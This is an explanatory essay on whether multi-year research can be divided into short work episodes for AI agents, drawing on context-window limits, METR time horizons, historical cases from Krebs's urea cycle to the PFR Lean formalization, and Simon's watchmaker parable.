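# Can long research programs be split into short episodes of work?

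## The question and the terms it needs

Some research programs stay on one problem for years, and people who study how AI might do research disagree about what holds such work together. A small example illustrates the disagreement. A chemist works on a reaction all Monday and returns to it on Tuesday. In another laboratory, the chemist leaves for good after Monday, and a successor who never met her takes over on Tuesday with her notebook. In both laboratories, work resumes after a break, and the person resuming it can read that Monday's batch failed. The returning chemist also remembers that the flask looked cloudy an hour before the failure, that she half suspects the supplier, and that she already considered and rejected the obvious fix. The successor knows such things only if the departing chemist wrote them down.

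Nobody works for five years without stopping, so hard research can't literally need unbroken serial thought. The dispute is about what carries over from before a break to after it. The phrase "unbroken serial thought" also combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

Someone who says a long research program cannot be split into short episodes may be making any of three claims. The first is that the work has serial dependence, meaning that a step cannot begin until somebody knows the result of a previous step. Long multiplication on paper has serial dependence, since each column needs the carry from the column before, yet one clerk can stop halfway and another can finish from the same sheet. The second claim is that the work cannot be interrupted. This is true when a person does the same multiplication in her head, because a phone call at the fourth digit sends her back to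 the start. The steps and their order are the same, but the intermediate results are not on paper. The third claim is that a single mind must do all the work. A technician who has spent a year looking at stained slides may spot a bad one at a glance. She can take a month's holiday and lose little of that skill, but she cannot pass it to her replacement by leaving a note.

Serially dependent work does not necessarily need one continuous mind. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives a typical example of a task lasting several hours: debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This work is serially dependent, but whether it also needs one mind depends on whether someone new could work from a list of failed fixes. A list would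 probably be enough for a dozen fixes, but it is much less clear whether one could convey three weeks of impressions about which parts of the system are fragile.

### Three kinds of break

An episode is a bounded stretch of work. When it ends, the worker loses whatever she has neither written down nor learned well enough to retain. The carried-over state is everything passed from one episode to the next, including notes, code, data, proofs and summaries. What else is available in the next episode depends on the kind of break.

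| Break | Who resumes | Written record | General skill | Memory of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The same mind | Survives | Survives | Survives, apart from ordinary forgetting |
| Reset | A worker with the same skills | Survives | Survives | Gone, except for what is in the record |
| Handover | A different worker | Survives | The newcomer's own, better or worse | Gone, except for what is in the record |

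The chemist who slept had a pause, and the successor with the notebook took part in a handover. Resets hardly ever happen to people. The nearest case is severe amnesia, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, draws a comparison with *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and relies on notes to himself. For AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task), resets are routine. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each one arrives remembering nothing of the previous shift. The comparison is accurate about memory loss but less accurate about skills, which vary between engineers but are the same across instances of one model.

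The distinction matters when interpreting evidence about people. Someone who returns to her own work after an interruption has had a pause, so her experience will tend to make splitting look less disruptive than it is for a model. Human handovers can make a break look worse than it would be for a model, because the newcomer may lack skills that a second instance of the same model would have. They can also make it look less disruptive, because the predecessor is often available to answer questions.

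### Where a language model keeps what it knows

A language model has knowledge in its weights, in its context window and, if its developers arrange for it, in files.

A model's weights are the numbers fixed by training. They store the information available to the model before it receives any input, from French grammar to standard results in organic chemistry.

The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Instructions, messages, documents, tool output and the model's own replies all take up room in it. The larger Claude models currently have a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's lesson. Models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills, so adding more text does not always help.

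Files sit outside the window. When a model saves a note to a file, the note has no effect on what the model does until the software around the model puts it back into the window at the start of a later session.

The weights correspond roughly to the chemist's education, the window to what she has in mind and on the bench, and the files to her notebook. But years of work on a reaction also change the chemist herself, while a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, however long the model works. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job rather than from reading notes about it.

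Models can resume work after a pause with less loss than people can. The software sends the whole context window to the model again at every turn, so a conversation can stop for a month and resume with every word in place. This works only while the window has room, so a model's episode ends when the text fills the window, largely regardless of how much time has passed.

At that point developers usually turn to compaction, which replaces a long working record with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. Compaction falls between a pause and a reset. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that keeps the last few turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and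 drops redundant messages and tool output. The agent then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently.

A summary can safely omit some details. If an agent searched a database and can run the search again, it needs only a record of the search. Other omissions are serious, and Anthropic's engineers warn that an overly aggressive summary can drop "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Whoever writes the summary has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter, and in research an oddity from the second week may make sense only in the thirtieth week. Developers can write their own instructions for the summary when the standard one omits something a later step needs, but that helps only with omissions they can foresee.

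Reasoning can also be lost without compaction. With many older Claude models, Anthropic's software removes the model's thinking from earlier turns, so the next turn starts from the conclusions alone. These models could therefore go through a small reset mid-conversation, even with plenty of space left in the context window. With most newer Claude models, the software keeps the thinking by default.

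### The two views

On one view, a long research program is a chain of tasks that each take hours or days, and written records are enough to connect them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a strong argument for something like this in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), though her subject is mostly software. She argues that a one-hour job, such as fixing one failing test, is almost impossible to divide because the right next action depends on everything the programmer has just done. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts interfere with one another. A month-long job divides well, and may even go better with a design document and a list of separate assignments. Teams nearly always can and should break up projects that need several person-years.

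Work therefore gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some instances would spend their working week dividing the goal into pieces, and others would carry out those pieces. They would keep records good enough that no instance had to build up a lasting understanding of the whole project.

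She does not think this will fully work. Even on carefully tracked projects, people benefit from a sense of the larger picture that their assignments leave out, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. She also accepts that a mathematician who spends a year struggling with one hard conjecture may be doing a genuine year-long task.

The argument has a further gap, which matters more for research than for shop websites. Dividing a project among ten people who work side by side differs from dividing it among ten people who work one after another. The ten engineers on a year-long project may well all stay for the year and keep learning about it. The fact that teams can split large projects is therefore good evidence that no single person has to do everything, but much weaker evidence that nobody has to stay for long.

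The opposing view is that long research depends on understanding that a researcher builds up slowly and never fully writes down. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which a person uses without having put it into words. After three years on a problem, a researcher can spot a wrongly shaped curve that a newcomer would miss, or drop an approach before she can explain why. Her notes contain only what she knew was worth recording, so a successor can learn every fact in them and still choose the next experiment badly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, makes the general claim that people achieve virtually all their intellectual feats by accumulating knowledge through experience, and that current AI systems cannot do the same.

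The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded more hopeful. In Patel's example, he asks a model to draft an essay with him passage by passage. Its suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs, and he rewrites each of them and shows it the result. Its suggestions then improve because it has picked up his taste, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why Patel cannot save a set of such rewrites as examples and load them at the start of the next session.

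The reply looks right for essays. By Patel's own account, the teaching came from a few rewritten paragraphs, and because those are text, they can be reused the next day. A research program is harder because the experience that formed a researcher's judgment may include years of failed experiments and conversations, much of it never written down. Even a complete transcript might not fit in the context window, or might take so long to read that the episode had little time left for new work. An episode's restart cost is the time it spends reading the carried-over state and working out where things stand before it can add anything. The disagreement between the two views is therefore about compression. If three years of experience can be condensed into something a newcomer can absorb in a small part of one episode, without losing the parts that guide decisions, then short episodes are enough.

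### What a time horizon measures, and what depends on the answer

If long research programs can be split into short episodes, many short-lived AI instances could do the work of one long-lived researcher, and a system that is reliable over a week might be enough to automate projects that take people years. Otherwise, better notes and larger context windows will help only up to a point, and automating the rest will require continual learning or something like it.

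The usual measure of how much work an AI can do in one go is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

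p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the typical time that successful people took on the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

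The hours in this definition are human hours. METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace at that success rate, and that the AI usually finishes much faster. Because the labor must be serial, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task.

These hours are also a newcomer's, because the people METR times know their field but not the particular task. When Kwa and colleagues compared workers on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, though some of that gap may reflect skill rather than familiarity. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon is thus closer to a day's work by a new hire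 than by someone who has been on the project for years, and the measure largely leaves out the accumulated understanding that the two views disagree about.

The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear for very long tasks. In its note, METR says a three-year horizon could mean that the AI matches a person who works on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job alone. There is no right answer because no task in the suite involves back-and-forth with a human.

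Forecasts of AI progress already depend on whether long tasks can be divided. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed that the calendar time a large team needs for a task is a better guide to its difficulty than the time one person would need alone. If he is right, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the time tasks become long enough to divide. METR's note reports that a forecasting model from the group AI Futures is highly sensitive to this kind of acceleration. Changing the parameter that governs it moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Easier division is only one possible source of such acceleration, but a 22-year spread is reason enough to look for a more direct measure of how well work can be divided. One candidate is the decomposed horizon, the shortest period T for which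 a supply of workers, each replaced after T, could still finish the project within a stated labor limit.

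## How four long pieces of research divided into shorter work

To measure a decomposed horizon directly, someone would have to replace a project's researchers on a fixed schedule for years and see whether the project still got finished. Studying past research is easier. The surviving accounts of the four cases below show fairly well where the work divided, what connected the pieces, and who, if anyone, understood the whole at the time.

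### Krebs and the urea cycle, 1931–32

When mammals break down surplus amino acids (the building blocks of protein), they produce ammonia, which is toxic. The liver turns it into harmless urea, but in 1930 nobody knew how. Hans Krebs joined the department of medicine at Freiburg in April 1931, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives, and worked out the answer about a year later.

Much of what is known about that year comes from the historian Frederic Holmes, whose book *Hans Krebs* draws on a complete set of the key laboratory notebooks and five years of interviews with Krebs.

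The work came in very short pieces. In a typical measurement, as the magazine ChemistryViews describes it, the experimenter shook a slice of fresh liver, about 0.3 mm thick, for an hour in a nutrient solution containing the compound being tested. He then added an enzyme that splits urea and releases carbon dioxide, and used the rise in gas pressure to calculate how much urea the slice had made. Krebs had learned to work with tissue slices under Otto Warburg in Berlin, but he had to improve the measurement and the salt solution before the results became reliable. After that, he and his doctoral student Kurt Henseleit could try one compound after another.

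They started without a hypothesis. The main steps, with a judgment about what each following step required, were these:

| Date | Experiment and result | What choosing the next step required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 October 1931 | Each amino acid they added raised urea output, arginine especially | Working through a list |
| 26 October 1931 | Amino acids and ammonia together gave more urea than either alone | The notebook, and the habit of asking which ingredient matters |
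| 15 November 1931 | The amino acid ornithine, together with ammonia, gave a great deal more urea than either alone | The notebook, and the habit of varying the dose |
| From 14 January 1932 | One molecule of ornithine was enough for about 20 of urea, and the reaction used none of it up | The notebook, textbook chemistry and a library |
| 28 April 1932 | Citrulline, a rare compound, also gave substantial urea | Writing the paper |

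Krebs published the full account in June 1932. In modern form it consists of three reactions:

ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water

citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water

arginine + water → ornithine + urea

The first reaction uses ornithine and the third releases it, so the liver can keep reusing a small amount. Chemists already knew the third reaction, and the discovery was that the other two lead back to it.

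In the autumn of 1931, a competent stranger could probably have chosen the next steps from the notebook alone. After 26 October, the natural follow-up was to test the amino acids one at a time with ammonia, and ornithine is an amino acid. Krebs was less direct. He tried ammonia with all kinds of compounds, including glucose and lactate, and Henseleit reached ornithine almost incidentally at the end of a long series. As far as the dates show, remembering the project gave them no advantage.

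The later steps are harder to judge. Two months passed between the ornithine result and the experiments that varied its concentration. Krebs and Henseleit had the crucial reading on paper throughout, but did not immediately see what it meant. A newcomer might have seen it sooner, or might never have seen it. No one would have found citrulline by rereading the notebook. Krebs worked out on paper that it could be the missing intermediate, then had to write to the only two research groups that had any. But chemists had isolated it from watermelons in 1914 and published the fact, so a successor with the same training could have found it too. A language model has this kind of knowledge in its weights, so a reset leaves it intact.

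Downes points out in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that scientists write down results and repeatable procedures but seldom their reasons. The physicist Robert Millikan's notebooks, for example, had columns of figures and comments such as "beautiful, publish this". So when Holmes explains why Krebs moved from one experiment to another, some of the explanation may come from the interviews, which took place years after the discovery and would not have been available to a successor working from the notebooks in January 1932.

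Downes also notes, following Holmes, that for much of the time Henseleit did all the experiments and took all the notes while Krebs pursued more theoretical work and other projects. So Krebs was often planning from notes that Henseleit had taken. He could presumably ask Henseleit about anything unclear, whereas after a real handover a successor often can't ask the person who took the notes.

*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a computer program the two built using Holmes's history. It is the closest case to a stranger working with only the notebook. The program attaches an expected result to every experiment it proposes, and a human user types in the actual result. If the result falls outside the expected range, the program drops its earlier goals and concentrates on explaining the surprise. For each hypothesis, it stores a short tally of the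 evidence for and against and of the effort spent on it. KEKADA rediscovered the urea cycle. Of its 43 rules, 28 apply to any field, 15 are specific to a field such as biochemistry, and none is specific to urea.

That is some evidence that choosing well in this project took little memory of the project. It is weaker than it looks, because Kulkarni and Simon derived their rules from scientists who had succeeded, so they already knew which habits had worked. They also acknowledge that scientists use many other rules of thumb, and that the program as it stood would not make a good experimental scientist. Downes objects that KEKADA represents one discoverer when there were two, and that the exchange between them was part of how they made the discovery.

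A year later, Krebs's work had a real break. According to ChemistryViews, he made his last German notebook entry on 11 April 1933, the university suspended him the next day because he was Jewish, and he ran his first real experiment in Cambridge on 23 July. In a paper he submitted in May, he stated the question he had been forced to leave open, which was what kidney cells make from ammonia and certain amino acids, particularly glutamic acid. He went on to answer it himself in Cambridge, and his co-workers had even shipped his instruments to him, so the break was only a pause. But the question fitted into one printed sentence, and any biochemist with the equipment could have taken it up.

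Holmes came to stress continuity. In his last book, which the physicist Allan Franklin reviewed for American Scientist (2005), he argued that each episode in a scientist's work connects to everything the scientist has experienced before, and that researchers stay in narrow fields because expertise takes so long to build. Krebs spent nearly his whole career on intermediary metabolism, the chemistry by which cells process nutrients. But this continuity includes both skill and memory of particular projects, and a reset would separate the two. Krebs gained his skill from years with Warburg, and another Warburg student might share it. A reset would have erased his memory of the urea project, which seems to have mattered less in this case.

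### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem, 1986–94

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it indirectly. If there were a solution with n equal to a prime p of 5 or more, mathematicians could use it to write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

This is an elliptic curve, a type that number theorists have long studied. In 1986 Ken Ribet completed a proof that such a curve could not be modular, meaning roughly that no function from a certain family of highly symmetric functions could encode its arithmetic. A famous conjecture held that every elliptic curve is modular. Proving it for a large enough class of curves would therefore also prove Fermat's theorem.

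Wiles could build on Ribet's theorem without having shared the years of thought behind it, because a theorem states in full what the next person may assume.

The next stage left almost no public record. According to Info Nexus' *Fermat's Last Theorem*, an unsigned web history, Wiles worked in secret at Princeton from 1986 to 1993 and avoided circulating drafts that would show competitors his approach. He turned the conjecture into a comparison between two algebraic objects. One describes all the candidates of a certain kind, and the other describes only those that come from modular functions. If the two objects are equal, every candidate is modular. To prove them equal, he needed to limit the size of a third object, for which he used a technique called an Euler system.

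By his own account, Wiles took the last step before announcing the proof while casually looking at a paper by the mathematician Barry Mazur. One sentence mentioned a nineteenth-century construction, and he realized he could use it to handle the one family of curves his method did not yet cover. Anyone could have read that sentence, but Wiles saw its use because he knew exactly what was missing. A good note describing the missing piece might have prepared a successor to notice the sentence too, though she would have needed much the same command of the subject to see that a remark about something else filled the gap.

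Wiles announced his proof in Cambridge on 23 June 1993, and other mathematicians began to check it. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* describes how Nick Katz, one of the reviewers, would email Wiles, and Wiles would supply a fix. In late August one of the answers failed to satisfy the reviewers, and when Wiles looked harder he saw that Katz had found a serious gap in the Euler system argument. Wiles handed over checking more successfully than any other stage. Katz worked from the written argument, could ask Wiles questions, and found a fault that Wiles had missed after seven years immersed in the work.

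The repair took another year. Stewart (1995) recalls in *Fermat's Final Fling* that by the autumn of 1994 some experts expected at least three more years of hard work, and others doubted that anyone would ever fill the gap. On 19 September 1994 Wiles, who had brought in his former student Richard Taylor, saw how to complete the proof. Faltings (1995) states in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that Taylor and Wiles's paper goes around the gap rather than closing it.

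Wiles may have repaired the proof with a method he had earlier put aside. Info Nexus reports that the repair used Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, but does not mention an earlier attempt with it. In the usual story, which goes back to Wiles's own recollections, he tried Iwasawa theory first and gave it up in favor of the Euler system. In 1994, while examining why the Euler system failed, he saw that the failed argument supplied what his Iwasawa approach had lacked.

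If the story is right, Wiles drew on two kinds of knowledge. One was his general expertise in Iwasawa theory, which would survive a reset. He was already an authority on the subject before he began on Fermat, and according to his Abel Prize (2016) biography, he and Mazur proved its central conjecture in 1984. The other was his memory of exactly where his first attempt had stalled, which was specific to the project and would be lost unless he had written it down. A short summary of seven years' work might easily have included the line "Iwasawa theory: tried, does not work", and a successor who trusted it would have avoided the approach that succeeded. If the summary had described the precise obstacle, the successor could still have returned to that approach.

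This is a strong example for the view that long research depends on accumulated understanding, but it rests on recollection, and Holmes found that scientists' recollections of sudden insights can be unreliable. The geneticist Seymour Benzer remembered one of his results as a sudden insight, but when he and Holmes went through his laboratory records, they found that it had taken shape over 15 months. Wiles was also not the only person who could work on the problem. Taylor joined late and learned enough to become co-author of the repair, although he had trained with Wiles and had Wiles to talk to.

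### Polymath1, 2009

Wiles worked largely alone in his attic until he announced his proof in 1993. The mathematician Tim Gowers later tried the opposite, asking on his blog in January 2009 whether large numbers of people could solve a mathematical problem together. He meant a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (quoted in Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*), unlike the search for large prime numbers, which can be divided among thousands of computers.

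Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem for the trial, which he named Polymath1. The letters 1, 2 and 3 form nine words of length 2, which make up a tic-tac-toe board. A line comes from a template that contains at least one x, such as 1x or xx, by replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3. The template 1x gives 11, 12, 13, and xx gives 11, 22, 33. According to the theorem, for an alphabet of any size and any fraction δ above zero, if n is large enough, every set that contains at least a fraction δ of all words of length n contains a complete line.

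Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the existing proof relied on advanced techniques from other branches of mathematics. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. Unlike researchers working on an open conjecture, the participants therefore knew that the statement they were trying to prove was true.

Gowers announced a solution within six weeks. *Polymath equals user innovation* (Udell, 2009) quotes Michael Nielsen's count of more than 1,000 mathematical comments on the blogs of Gowers and Terence Tao. But Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that just six participants, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work.

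Polymath1 was divided into comments, each of which picked up from whatever earlier comments its author had read. Gowers and Nielsen, in a *Nature* essay that opendotdotdot's *Open Source Mathematics* (2009) reproduces in part, described the blogs and wiki as "a collective short-term working memory", but participants also kept their own memories after posting. The people who did most of the work could return to the discussion day after day, and they remembered what others had tried, what they themselves had left unsaid, and which idea had seemed promising before the conversation moved elsewhere. The breaks in Polymath1 were therefore many overlapping pauses, which makes it a less extreme case of splitting research into short episodes than it looks. It is good evidence that several people can share the search for an unknown proof, but it shows very little about whether any of them could have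 been replaced halfway.

The work after the solution suggests that the written record was hard to use by itself. The group took longer to write up the argument as a paper than to find it, partly because the proof was scattered across hundreds of comments, and did not post the paper until October. The group's members had written those comments and still remembered the discussion, but a newcomer would have had to do the same reconstruction before adding anything.

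Gowers's explanation of the group's speed also limits what the case can show about AI. He told *Scientific American* that mathematicians lose weeks or months on approaches that fail, and that an approach that looks promising to one expert may look obviously fruitless to another. The group was fast because its members had different knowledge. A fresh instance of the same model has the same training as the one it replaces, so it would be more likely to pursue the same failing approach.

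### The Freiman–Ruzsa formalization, 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Gowers, Tao and two colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR, in its best-known setting. This setting concerns a set A of strings of zeros and ones, all of the same length, which are added digit by digit without carrying. If the set of all pairwise sums is at most K times as large as A, then A is nearly a subgroup, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. A limited number of shifted copies of one subgroup, no larger than A, can cover A. The conjecture was that this number grows no faster than a fixed power of K.

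Tao then started a project to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. On 13 November, he described the project as only just getting started, according to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of discussions among Lean users. The project took about three weeks.

Volunteers could work this fast because they shared a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into small lemmas and comes with a published dependency graph. Kirancodes, a programmer's web log, explains that each node of the graph is a definition, a lemma or a theorem, and that its color indicates how far along the formalization of that piece is. An arrow between two nodes means that one relies on the other. Here is a simplified example with five pieces, based on the early discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive:

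| Piece | Relies on |
|---|---|
| A. Ruzsa covering lemma | Nothing else in the project |
| B. Definition of Ruzsa distance, a measure of how far apart two random quantities are | Nothing else in the project |
| C. Basic facts about the distance | B |
| D. The theorem restated in terms of entropy, a measure of randomness | B and C |
| E. The final theorem | A and D |

Suppose that each piece takes one day. Someone can prove A immediately. The longest chain is B, C, D, E, which would take four days, however many volunteers there were, if each piece had to wait for the one before it. However, a person working on E needs only the exact statement of D, and can leave its proof to somebody else. Lean users therefore write stubs, which are statements with the proof left blank. If one person spends the first day on the definition and all the statements, four others can prove A, C, D and E simultaneously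 on the second day, and the whole job takes two days.

Stubs work when the statements are correct. If the definition in B is wrong, the people working on C, D and E may have to start again. In the actual project, most of the proof relied on the Ruzsa distance, so it was very important to get that definition right early. The final derivation took up about a page of the original paper, and volunteers could treat it as a small separate job.

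Few volunteers needed to understand the whole project. Tao remarked on how much "decoupling" the method achieved. Some contributors proved a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof. Mathematicians who did understand it worked on the blueprint without needing to know how Lean works, while Lean experts refined the technical side without expertise in the mathematics. The computer checked every finished lemma, so nobody had to trust a stranger's work or ask about the reasoning behind it. A lemma specified in advance is also a convenient task for an AI system.

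Tao (2023) explained on 27 November that he could write the blueprint before most of the Lean work because the project was short and elementary, and that he took much of it from the research paper. For a larger project, he expected a sizeable group to develop the blueprint while the formalization was already under way. Dividing the work into small pieces took the volunteers little effort because four mathematicians had already found the proof and written it up.

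### Dividing work before and after anyone understands it

Side by side, the four cases look like this:

| | Krebs | Wiles | Polymath1 | PFR formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a year | Eight years | Six weeks, then months of writing | About three weeks |
| Pieces | Experiments of a few hours | Stages of unknown length | Blog comments | Lemmas |
| Links | Notebook and conversation | Private notes and memory | Comments, wiki and memory | Exact statements, checked by computer |
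| Who held the whole picture | Krebs | Wiles, later also Taylor | A core of about six people | Tao and others who knew the paper |
| Route known at the start? | No | No | No, but the theorem was known to be true | Yes |

The PFR project divided most easily, probably because it was the only one of the four in which somebody already knew how to reach the result. Once a proof exists, its author can list every piece and what each piece relies on. People still searching for a proof don't have that list, and producing it is most of their work.

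The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be divided into shorter work only after someone understood it. Between 1986 and 1994, Wiles could not have posted a list of lemmas for volunteers to prove, because he did not know which lemmas he would need, and one that he relied on in 1993 turned out to have no valid proof. SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN*, a mathematics blog's roundup from 2023, reports that Kevin Buzzard had won a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the theorem in Lean. Buzzard says this would only reduce the theorem to major results of the 1980s, and the blog still calls the plan extremely ambitious. Work divided after someone understands it can therefore also take years, but people can share it because it consists of filling in known steps.

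The difference is so large because stubs are much riskier in a search than in a formalization. A volunteer who assumes an unproved lemma during a formalization takes little risk, since the paper already contains a proof. During a search, no proof exists yet, and the assumption could be wrong. If a team had split up Wiles's argument in 1992, one group could have worked on the Euler system bound while the others assumed it held. Everything the others built on it would have been in doubt in August 1993.

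Suppose a finished argument has ten steps of one day each, and at every step the researcher faces three plausible options, only one of which is right. Someone who already knows the route needs ten days. Someone who doesn't, but who discovers each wrong choice within a day, needs at most 30. If wrong choices can be discovered only at the end, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, complete routes to consider. Real research is less tidy, and a good researcher rules out most options before trying them. But the finished argument has the same ten steps in all three cases, so it doesn't show how hard it would have been to divide the search.

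Krebs was close to the favorable end of this range. He did not know the route, but he could correct himself within hours using a gas pressure reading, so a worker who could run the next sensible experiment did not need to see far ahead. Wiles was closer to the other end, working for years before anyone checked the argument and found a flaw that had been there for some time. Short episodes can still work when the route is unknown, but they become much riskier when evidence that a direction is wrong arrives late, because the worker must then rely on judgment, which notes may not convey.

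Ajeya Cotra has suggested that some AI instances could spend their working week dividing a large goal into assignments for others. The PFR formalization was organized in roughly this way, with Tao as the planner. Nobody could have written a full plan for Krebs's project in October 1931, but a plan for the next few days was enough. The suggestion is most doubtful for research like Wiles's, where the right assignments depended on knowing why earlier ones had failed.

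### The trouble with famous successes

All four cases are known because they succeeded, which skews the sample. Historians had little reason to interview the people involved when a laboratory lost its leading chemist and her successor got nowhere, so failed handovers, which would be evidence against splitting, are largely missing. Also missing are the routine successes in which one postdoc took over from another and the work went on as before. These would be evidence for splitting, but nobody knows which group is larger.

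Fame also affects which records survive. Krebs tended to keep papers anyway, but The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs, FRS*, adds that the acclaim of 1932 made him aware of the value of his research. The urea cycle then attracted unusual attention, and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science names three scholars who investigated it independently, Holmes, Herbert Simon and Gerd Graßhoff. Few discoveries have been described experiment by experiment in such detail, and those few may be the ones whose logic is easiest to follow from a notebook.

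Hindsight can also distort the account, because a historian who knows the answer can make each step seem to lead toward it. Holmes worried about this, and Times Higher Education's *In search of that Eureka moment* describes his remedy. He told the story day by day from the notebooks without compressing it, though he thought this only partly solved the problem. The judgments above about what a stranger could have done next have the same weakness, since it is easy to call ornithine an obvious thing to test once we know it was the answer.

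Polymath1 is the least vulnerable of the four to hindsight bias, because participants recorded their false starts as they made them and Gowers announced the attempt before anyone knew whether it would work. However, he chose the problem himself. A fairer sample would start with research projects when a central person left and follow all of them, including those that produced no results.

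## What it costs to stop and restart

Even a project that divides neatly can go slowly if each worker spends most of an episode finding out where things stand. At worst, a break also destroys work. The best-known illustration is a parable in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

### Simon's watchmakers

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds subassemblies of ten parts, which hold together once they are complete. He joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the subassembly he was building.

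Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Call this chance p, and let q = 1 − p. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps it takes to put n parts together, counting every attempt to add a part as one step. The watchmaker must first get n − 1 parts together, which takes Eₙ₋₁ steps on average, and then try to add one more. With probability p the phone rings during that attempt, and he has to do everything again. So

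Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + p·Eₙ

which rearranges to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/q. Since zero parts take zero steps, E₁ is 1/q, E₂ is 1/q + 1/q², and in general

Eₙ = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ = (1 − qⁿ)/(p·qⁿ)

*Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) gives the same formula, with p and q swapped, for the average wait until a run of successes of a given length, such as ten heads in a row from a biased coin.

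For Tempus, n is 1,000 and qⁿ is about 0.000043, so he needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora must complete 111 subassemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself). Each takes about 10.6 steps on average, for a total of about 1,170. Tempus needs about 2,000 times as many steps as Hora.

Simon's own ratio was about 4,000. He multiplied the number of attempts each man makes by the work lost in an interrupted attempt, which he put at 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. Five is about right for Hora's interrupted attempts, but nine out of ten of his attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten steps. Hora's average over all attempts is about 9.6 steps, nearly double Simon's figure, so the true ratio is about half of Simon's.

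The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of a call per part | Tempus's steps per watch | Hora's steps per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,170 |

When no calls interrupt them, Tempus is faster than Hora, because Hora's subassemblies require 110 extra joins. The two men are equally fast at roughly one call for every 4,800 parts. Likewise, a researcher who is never interrupted has little reason to tidy each day's work so that a stranger could continue it, and the tidying would slow her down.

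Simon's phone rings at random, whereas an AI agent's episode usually ends at a predictable limit. A predictable limit is worse for Tempus. If the phone rang after exactly every 100 steps, he would never finish a watch, because he needs 1,000 steps in a row without a call. Random calls allow such a run only rarely, which is why a watch takes him 2.3 million steps. Hora would lose almost no work, since every call would come just as he completed a subassembly.

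Simon applied the parable to problem solving. He thought a partial result serves as a stable subassembly if a person can recognize it as progress. His example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting.

The clicks make the search much shorter, but the search of the silent safe is no harder to split into episodes. If the searcher tries the combinations in numerical order, she only needs to pass on the last number she tried, and a stranger can resume the search in seconds. The length of a problem therefore doesn't determine how much work it takes to restart. A two-week debugging job may take much more work to resume than a hopelessly long search.

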